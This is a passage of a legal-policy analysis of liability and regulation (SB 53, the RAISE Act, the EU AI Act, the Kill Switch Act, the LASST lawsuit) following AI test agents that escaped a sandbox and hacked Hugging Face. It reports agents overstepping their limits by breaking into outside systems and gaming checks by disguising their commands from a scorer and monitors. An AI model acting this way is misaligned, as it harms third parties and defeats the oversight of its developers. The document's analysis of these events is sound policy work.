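Only the last of these is clearly strict liability, since the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". For a careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill waives this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* observes that the bill does not define that phrase.

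Unlike the European directive, the bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, though it is unclear whether a company could sue. The bill's headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. But the section on who may bring a case lists only the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court could read that list as excluding Hugging Face.

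Hugging Face would also have trouble under the bill because the models that attacked it were still being tested. The strict-liability provision concerns a system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and the prototype was never sold or distributed. The provision on careless design seems more promising, since "design" includes training and testing, but the bill also ties proof of an alternative design to the time of sale or distribution.

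A customer such as the travel agency would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the agency from the case once a solvent developer was before it. Contract terms that waived claimants' rights or unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable.

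The new rules would apply to any suit filed after the bill became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has made a proposal aimed more directly at outsiders. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that these third parties could seek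 damages.

A discussion draft comes before a formal bill, so its terms may change. How much a final version would help Hugging Face or the hotel would depend on whether they still had to prove carelessness and whether they could recover purely financial loss.

Other proposals take different approaches. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes a Senate discussion draft that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

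### Open-weight models

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor what people do with their copies or switch them off. It may also earn nothing from downloads, and so have no sales over which to spread the cost of accidents. If such developers stopped publishing models, a future victim with a log full of attack code might have no open-weight model like GLM-5.2 to use.

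Legislators can write exemptions into liability without fault, as the European Parliament and Council did in their product liability directive for free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product, so an injured person has someone to sue. The exemption may not help a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services, because the directive also covers products that companies supply free in the course of business.

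Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change that the developer authorised or should reasonably have expected. People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a claimant could argue that the developer should have expected their removal.

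A complete exemption for open-weight developers would be a mistake because it would reward a developer for publishing its riskiest model instead of selling controlled access to it. A better rule would treat these developers like other developers for accidents in their own tests, which they fully control, and require proof of carelessness for what strangers later do with the model.

### Fewer tests

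The earlier calculation shows how strict liability could stop a valuable safety test. Strict liability could be especially harmful if it applied to tests but not to released models, since a developer could then save money by testing less and letting the public discover the faults.

Strict liability for released models would largely correct this. Suppose the $3 million of public benefit in the example comes entirely from preventing accidents after the model's release. If the developer had to pay for those accidents, the test would be worth $4.5 million to it instead of $1.5 million, so it would run the test even though precautions and expected compensation cost $3 million. The objection still holds when the benefit goes mainly to other developers, but public funding is then a better answer than leaving outsiders with the loss.

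Another option is to give companies immunity if they agree to measures such as outside audits and disclosure. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts this "carrot" with the "stick" of liability. Immunity might encourage developers to be more open about their tests. But an audited test could do the same damage to the hotel's website, so any such scheme should at least leave the hotel some way to recover its loss.

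University laboratories and small evaluators need separate treatment. Strict liability for a $50 million accident could put a non-profit out of business, and many such organizations would stop testing dangerous models. A legislature could require the developer that supplied the model to compensate injured outsiders first, then let it recover the money from the evaluator if the evaluator had been careless.

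### Developers in their customers' markets

Kahn's third concern is that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If the developer must pay for every accident with the agency's assistant, it may prefer to run the booking service itself, so that it can control how the assistant behaves and keep the agency's profit. A developer that stayed out of the travel business might still refuse to supply small agencies whose safety practices it could not check.

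The AI LEAD Act could make this more likely. An agency that used the model as intended would usually drop out of the case, leaving the developer to pay for risks that the agency was better placed to control. Under the European directive, a seller that puts its own brand on a product remains liable to the victim alongside the developer, and national law decides how they split the cost. The agency then has a reason to limit its assistant's booking attempts, and the developer can charge more to customers with worse records.

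Some developers would probably enter their customers' markets anyway because they can make money there. Strict liability would add to that incentive mainly where a customer's use is risky and the developer cannot recover the cost from the customer. In those cases, it may be safer for the developer to run the service itself, though competition authorities would have reason to watch prices.

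## The case for public rules on testing and disclosure

A liability rule, however strict, helps the hotel only after it has suffered a loss, found out whose model caused it and gone to court. Supporters of public rules want governments to tell developers in advance how to run dangerous tests and make them report what goes wrong.

### What lawsuits miss

Lawsuits are slow. Ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the parties were still arguing about who could see the chats. A judgment about the July breach might not arrive until 2029, when the models involved will be long obsolete.

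Many victims will never sue because they don't know what happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 why this weakens liability. Suppose a test has a 5 per cent chance of costing outsiders $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000, but only one victim in five identifies the developer. The developer then expects to pay $20,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on a monitor that would prevent the loss, but a regulator could require it to do so.

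The same problem arises when a loss is larger than the company's worth. If a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-10,000 risk of a $500 billion disaster, the public's expected loss is $50 million but the developer's is $5 million, because it can't lose more than it has. It would turn down a $20 million precaution that removed the risk.

Shavell also saw the advantage of liability, since a company usually knows more about its own risks than a regulator does. This suggests that public rules work best for precautions that an official can describe and check, while courts can deal with the rest. Precautions that an official can check include isolating a test network, having someone on duty who can stop a run, and telling the owner of any system a model has entered.

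### What California requires for models kept in-house

Many safety rules take effect only when a company releases a product, so they can miss a model that is never released. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the main American law now in force on the most advanced models, and it does cover some internal use. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

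A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from this internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

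All frontier developers, large or not, must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law also requires developers to publish a report on each new model, but only when they deploy it, which means making it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator testing it. So OpenAI would never have had to publish a report on the prototype that carried out most of the July attack.

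SB 53 does not require developers to tell the victims of an incident. Developers report incidents to the state, and the public cannot obtain those reports through a records request. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year. If a model broke into a hotel's servers, its developer could comply fully with the law and the hotel might still not find out.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. On the figures given earlier, a developer could save about $10 million by dropping the monitoring from a training run that uses $50 million of computing. If its framework had promised that monitoring, the developer would still be about $9 million better off after paying one maximum penalty. Penalties for several violations, or the bad publicity, might outweigh the savings.

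ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger or a violation, which matters a good deal when tests are secret.

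### The July breach under California's definition

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What the law counts | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights, and nobody hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The right kind of conduct, but far too little damage |
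| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from certain kinds of conduct, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The July agents did both. The law counts intangible property, so stolen or corrupted data could add to the total. But if the breach cost Hugging Face $10 million, which may be an overestimate, the damage was a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold.

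The provision on deception is the only one that does not require injury or property damage. It might apply because METR and Redwood found agents disguising the commands they had run. OpenAI could reply that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, not its staff. It could also point to the exception for evaluations, but that covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and OpenAI was not trying to test whether its agents would disguise their commands.

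The harder requirement to meet is that the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for the state could argue that the case easily meets it, because 700 agents attacked a company that distributes software to much of the industry. OpenAI could answer that the examples of deception were minor and easy to spot, and that the hacking caused the damage.

California said the July breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours when, for example, a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The breach would have been much more likely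 to qualify under that rule. The legislature also dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53, after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

A breach can fall below the reporting threshold and still lead to a lawsuit by the state. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, when he sued the company on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old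 legal wrong that covers unreasonable interference with the public's rights, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, and it does not depend on SB 53's list of incidents. A state that wins such a case can usually obtain an order to fix the problem, which may protect other companies in the future but does not compensate Hugging Face.

A better definition would cover any case in which a developer's model enters an outsider's system without permission, whatever the damage. The developer would have to tell the system's owner as well as the state. This would not overwhelm officials with reports. Anthropic's search of its logs found only six such runs, and most of the tens of thousands of cases under review in September had no known effect on outsiders.

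### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought it much closer to California's law. The table compares both laws with the EU's general AI law, the AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
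| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the shorter deadline is New York's most obvious departure from California. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules, so New York may be able to adapt faster than it could through legislation. However, the final version is weaker than earlier drafts. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it omits their third-party audits and whistleblower protections,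 and covers only frontier models developed or operated in New York. The amendments also borrowed key definitions from California, so a break-in like July's might not count as an incident in New York either.

The EU AI Act is broader in some respects. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, with no billion-dollar minimum.

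The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it seems not to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. But under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, counts as the same model. If OpenAI's prototype came from the same run as a model on sale in Europe, the Act's duties would apply to it even during internal testing. A prototype from a new run might not be covered until its release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the July breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

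The code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, fills in the details. It asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act. OpenAI signed and Meta refused. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach.

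These deadlines would have done little to help Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models with the attack. If the breach had counted as an incident under all three regimes, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European code and 4 August in California. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, so it could have met all three. The delay came earlier, between the agents reaching the internet on 8 July and OpenAI making the connection on 20 July. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look harder for one, so a rule would have to require monitoring to shorten that delay.

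### What the White House demanded in October

The Trump administration had avoided binding rules until October. On 29 September, President Trump issued an executive order and signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

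On 9 October, Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, about the visa applications and other incidents. The task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to "remedy any and all harm", and called the process "not optional". It also expected Anthropic to offer help to the affected organisations and to any Americans who had been harmed. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the task force's full statement.

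The statement gives no date beyond "immediately", names no penalty and cites no statute that makes silence an offence. A White House statement alone cannot normally create a legal duty for private companies, and a hotel could not sue on it. The government can apply pressure in other ways. Kahn calls the order the closest the administration had come to a mandate, and notes that earlier voluntary requests strongly implied that companies that refused would face restrictions on releasing their products. That threat is credible because the Commerce Department had already used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, according to Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California.

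The task force's statement also clears up part of the argument over Anthropic's delay by dating the company's discovery of the incidents to late September. The State Department heard about the visa applications on 8 October, at least a week later. That delay would probably meet a 15-day deadline, but not a 72-hour one or an order to report immediately.

The demand's effect is hard to judge. The task force did not announce a public register, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has received or whether any victim has had help. Progress on the September accord is more visible. On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs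 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord remains nonbinding, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

To encourage reporting, the task force also urged federal agencies in November to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Smaller fines for companies that come forward could be a sensible trade, but extending the limits to compensation would be a bad one, because the hotel's loss is the same whether or not the developer reported it promptly.

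### Two bills in Congress

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from slowing a model down to a full shutdown if the model could cause catastrophic harm.

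Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and ignoring an emergency shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company that defied such an order for ten days could owe $200 million, which is 200 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

A shutdown order would have come too late to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know its models were responsible until the attack was over. Two other provisions might help victims more by requiring companies to report certain incidents to the department and to preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. Investigators could then at least ask for a preserved copy of a model like the July prototype, which METR and Redwood could not run.

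Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a bill, S. 2938, that would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A federal programme would address a weakness in the July review, whose reviewers could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to let them see.

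Neither bill looked close to passing when Solender wrote in mid-September. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. The president had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Like the AI LEAD Act, both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the session ends in January.

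A third group, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, was drafting a narrower bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz described the bill as dealing with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. By that description, it would not cover a test agent that broke into a hotel's servers.

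### Whether federal law would override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. It also lets the state accept a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own, so a developer can comply with both by meeting the federal one. New York's new office can similarly approve federal rules as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The state laws remain in force for now. President Trump's December 2025 executive order aimed to limit state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one generally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general have opposed a separate attempt to override state AI laws through the Federal Communications Commission, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California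 Attorney General's office, 2025).

The announcements of the Kill Switch Act do not mention pre-emption. If Congress passes a law that doesn't address it, courts override a state law mainly where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs the federal one. A federal shutdown power can easily coexist with a state rule requiring a report within 72 hours. A comprehensive federal standard would threaten state rules more, because companies would press Congress to make it the only standard.

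For victims, it matters most whether a federal AI law would also block their own lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a patient whose balloon catheter had burst in his artery could not sue the maker under state law over the device's design. Federal regulators had approved the device, and the medical device statute barred additional state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection keep her award against a drug company, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. Congress had not included a similar bar for drugs. A single clause in a federal AI law could therefore end negligence claims like Hugging Face's.

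### Objections to rules made in advance

Critics say that rules on AI age quickly, and SB 53 already shows some signs of this. Its reporting duty covers only models above the 10^26 threshold, but Kahn reports that Anthropic described the agent behind the October incidents as a "non-frontier research agent". A smaller model can still fill in a police form or break into a poorly protected server. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the law as a first step that starts with transparency and builds the evidence for later rules. That is a fair defence of a reporting law, as long as the law defines incidents broadly enough to collect that evidence.

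A rule based on what happened to the outsider would also stay useful longer than one based on the size of the model. A rule such as "Tell the owner of any system your model entered without permission" would have made sense in 2020 and probably still will in 2035.

Another objection is that rules favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 10 per cent from one earning $50 million. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A cynic may see this as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The revenue thresholds answer much of the objection, because they would exempt the company earning $50 million from California's heavier duties and from the Kill Switch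 Act. They would also exempt small companies with dangerous models, but reporting a break-in costs little, and a legislature could reasonably require that of everyone.

Rules may also achieve nothing if no one checks that they are followed. California has started to address this with two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by 2028 and set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But the assessments are for models released on the market, so they may miss a prototype that stays in the laboratory.

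### Whether obeying the rules should protect a developer in court

The most important objection for third parties is that a developer may use the rules to defend itself in court. It could argue that it must have been careful because it published its framework, sent in its summaries and reported on time.

Under SB 53 this argument can serve only as evidence, because the statute preserves every duty and remedy under other law. American courts likewise generally treat compliance with a safety statute as relevant to whether a company was careful, but not as proof. A violation can carry more weight. In California it can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. It is uncertain whether a break-in costing $10 million would qualify under SB 53, which is aimed at billion-dollar catastrophes.

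Compliance with SB 53 should not be a complete defence, mainly because the developer writes its own framework. A company could promise very little, keep the promise and owe the hotel nothing. Even a well-written framework could not anticipate every warning. For example, whether OpenAI acted reasonably when it resumed its tests on 7 July depends on what its staff had just learned.

Giving some credit to developers that do more than the minimum is easier to justify. A court or regulator could consider compliance when it sets a fine or decides on punitive damages, since both are meant to punish and deter. If an independent auditor has tried to break out of the test environment and failed, a legislature could go a little further and have courts presume that the developer took reasonable care over containment. The hotel could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the developer's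 staff had ignored an alert.

Such a presumption would be fair only if the hotel could see the audit and the alerts. A legislature that adopts this presumption should therefore require the developer to keep those records and give them to anyone with a plausible claim.

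## Whether a company answers for what its model did on its own

Breaking into other people's computers was illegal long before legislatures wrote rules for frontier models. A person who did to Hugging Face what the agents did in July could have been charged with several offences. But hacking laws usually apply only to people who know what they are doing, and a developer can say that it did not want the intrusion or know about it until it was over.

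### A suit by a group that nobody hacked

On 29 September 2026 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm from its own runaway agents, according to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

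Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit against OpenAI. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because "the obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Hugging Face may prefer to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which is its customer and gave it trusted access after the breach.

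LASST cannot sue in Hugging Face's place under California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. That statute lets the owner or lessee of a computer or its data sue a hacker, and LASST owned none of the machines. LASST sued instead under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of almost any other law. But the plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice.

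LASST claims in its complaint that it lost "dozens of hours" of staff time, according to Bot Mutiny. Employees set other projects aside to explain the breach to officials, advocacy groups and ordinary people, and have held three briefings so far. If the total was 60 hours at $75 an hour, the loss would be $4,500.

That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy, and the California Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property, as long as the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could reply that warning people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work, so the breach changed the subject of the briefings but caused the group no loss. A federal court would probably be less receptive, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024 that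 an organisation cannot gain the right to sue merely by spending money to oppose something.

A private plaintiff cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST has not asked for any, so Hugging Face would receive no money even if LASST won completely.

### The alleged offences

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking section 502 in three ways:

- **Access.** OpenAI allegedly entered Hugging Face's systems knowingly and without permission, or caused its agents to. LASST says agents used leaked credentials on 10 and 11 July to request access to private datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines.
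- **Data.** They allegedly took or used data without permission, including production credentials.
- **A "computer contaminant".** The statute uses this term for harmful code such as viruses. LASST says the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information.

OpenAI's technical report supports much of this account, so the parties may not seriously dispute the facts of the intrusion. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the breach "a serious incident" but the suit "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026). He did not explain why the suit lacked merit. The company's best argument is probably about the word "knowingly".

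LASST also has a claim that doesn't depend on that word. It argues that making outsiders bear the harm from unsafe decisions is unfair whether or not OpenAI broke the hacking law. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, some of which weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge could therefore reject the hacking claim and still let this one go to trial, where it would look much like a negligence argument.

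### What OpenAI had to know

California's Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowing the facts that make an act an offence. For OpenAI to have acted knowingly, someone there had to know that agents were entering computers without permission, but did not need to have heard of section 502.

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents themselves knowingly broke in and that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The second allegation is more conventional, and its strength depends on what the employees or officers had to know.

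OpenAI knew that it was testing hacking ability without its usual safeguards, because it had chosen to. Its staff also knew by early July that agents had taken over internal software. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew during the attack that agents were inside Hugging Face.

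The most natural reading of the statute requires that last kind of knowledge, or at least near certainty that the agents would get into someone's systems. A landlord who knows that a broken lock could lead to a burglary does not knowingly commit burglary by leaving it unrepaired.

**Wilful blindness** lets a court treat a person who avoided learning something as if he knew it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as knowledge. It held that a defendant must believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, which is a stricter test than carelessness or recklessness.

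*Global-Tech* was a federal patent case, so a California judge need not apply the same test to section 502. If the judge did, LASST would struggle to meet it, because OpenAI's responders investigated the alert in June and closed the gaps they found in July, which does not look like deliberate avoidance. An email in which someone at OpenAI rejected the automatic reviewer because its warnings would be awkward to have on file would be much better evidence of avoidance. LASST can ask for such documents only if its case reaches disclosure.

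OpenAI's size may help LASST. California law generally treats a company as having notice of what its employees ought to pass on to it, so the leaders' ignorance of the early signs is not a complete defense. Courts disagree more about whether a plaintiff can combine what several employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where different employees knew about different parts of a customer's cash withdrawals. But even together, OpenAI's staff might have known only that agents had escaped before.

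OpenAI's account of when it found out could matter here. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's July statement that its own team had discovered the activity. The later account helps OpenAI deny that it knew about the activity at the time, but makes its monitoring look worse.

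### The order LASST wants

LASST has asked the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. This would add little to existing law. If a model escaped during another test and entered a hotel's booking system, and OpenAI again said that nobody knew, it would have a defence under both the order and the statute.

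Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. An order about specific precautions would be more likely to do so. A judge could, for instance, forbid OpenAI from restarting a hacking test after an escape until someone outside the research team has established how the agents got out. LASST's request for an end to unfair practices might allow such an order, though judges are cautious about directing a company's research.

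No court appears to have ruled on LASST's claims by early December.

### What section 1714.46 takes away

LASST relies on a California law, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Under section 1714.46, a developer can't call an agent's choice to attack an intervening act when no person chose the attack. The developer can still call Anna's crime an intervening act if she attacks the hotel on purpose.

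The section expressly allows other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The table applies the section to arguments a developer might make after one of its test agents enters the hotel's servers.

| The developer's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| "The agent did it by itself, so we are not responsible." | No |
| "No reasonable developer could have foreseen this kind of behaviour." | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
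| "The hotel's records were already lost when the agent arrived." | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| "The testing company left the network open." | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| "Nobody here knew that the agent had got in." | Yes, if the claim requires knowledge |

The first two arguments are hard to separate. A developer can still tell the jury that the agent found a route nobody had thought of, as long as it presents this as evidence of what a careful company could have expected. Jurors will therefore hear much of the same testimony, and the judge will have to tell them what they may use it for.

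Shared fault can also reduce what the developer pays. Suppose the hotel loses $100,000, has a valid negligence claim, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the developer, 30 per cent on the testing company and 10 per cent on the hotel, which had ignored a warning to change its passwords. The hotel can recover $90,000, and under California's joint-liability rule it can collect all of that from the developer.

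Even when a defence is barred, the plaintiff must still prove its case. In a negligence suit, the hotel must show that the developer was careless and that this caused a loss the law compensates. In a suit under section 502, LASST must show knowledge. When OpenAI denies that it knew, it is disputing something LASST has to prove rather than blaming the agents.

LASST has another difficulty with the wording. The section applies to AI that allegedly harmed *the plaintiff*, but the agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST lost staff time because it decided to respond. OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply to this suit, although a judge might consider that a narrow reading of a law meant to stop companies from blaming their software.

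The same section applies to users. If Anna asks an assistant to book one hotel room and it breaks into the booking system, she may not use the defense that the assistant acted on its own. She can still argue, with good reason, that she could not have foreseen the break-in.

### The federal hacking statute

The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. Intent seems even harder to prove against OpenAI than knowledge, and section 1714.46 would not help, because a state cannot remove defences to a federal claim.

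The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security, but the program copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the prosecution had to show that he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

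Under *Morris*, a developer that sent an agent into a stranger's network could not defend itself by arguing that the agent did more harm than planned. OpenAI's position was different, because Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents out of them. Part of the statute covers damage caused recklessly, but the access that led to the damage must still be intentional.

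A victim who can prove intent can use the federal law to recover the cost of responding to a break-in if losses reach $5,000 in a year. But Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software, and OpenAI might use this exclusion against a complaint that its sandbox was badly built.

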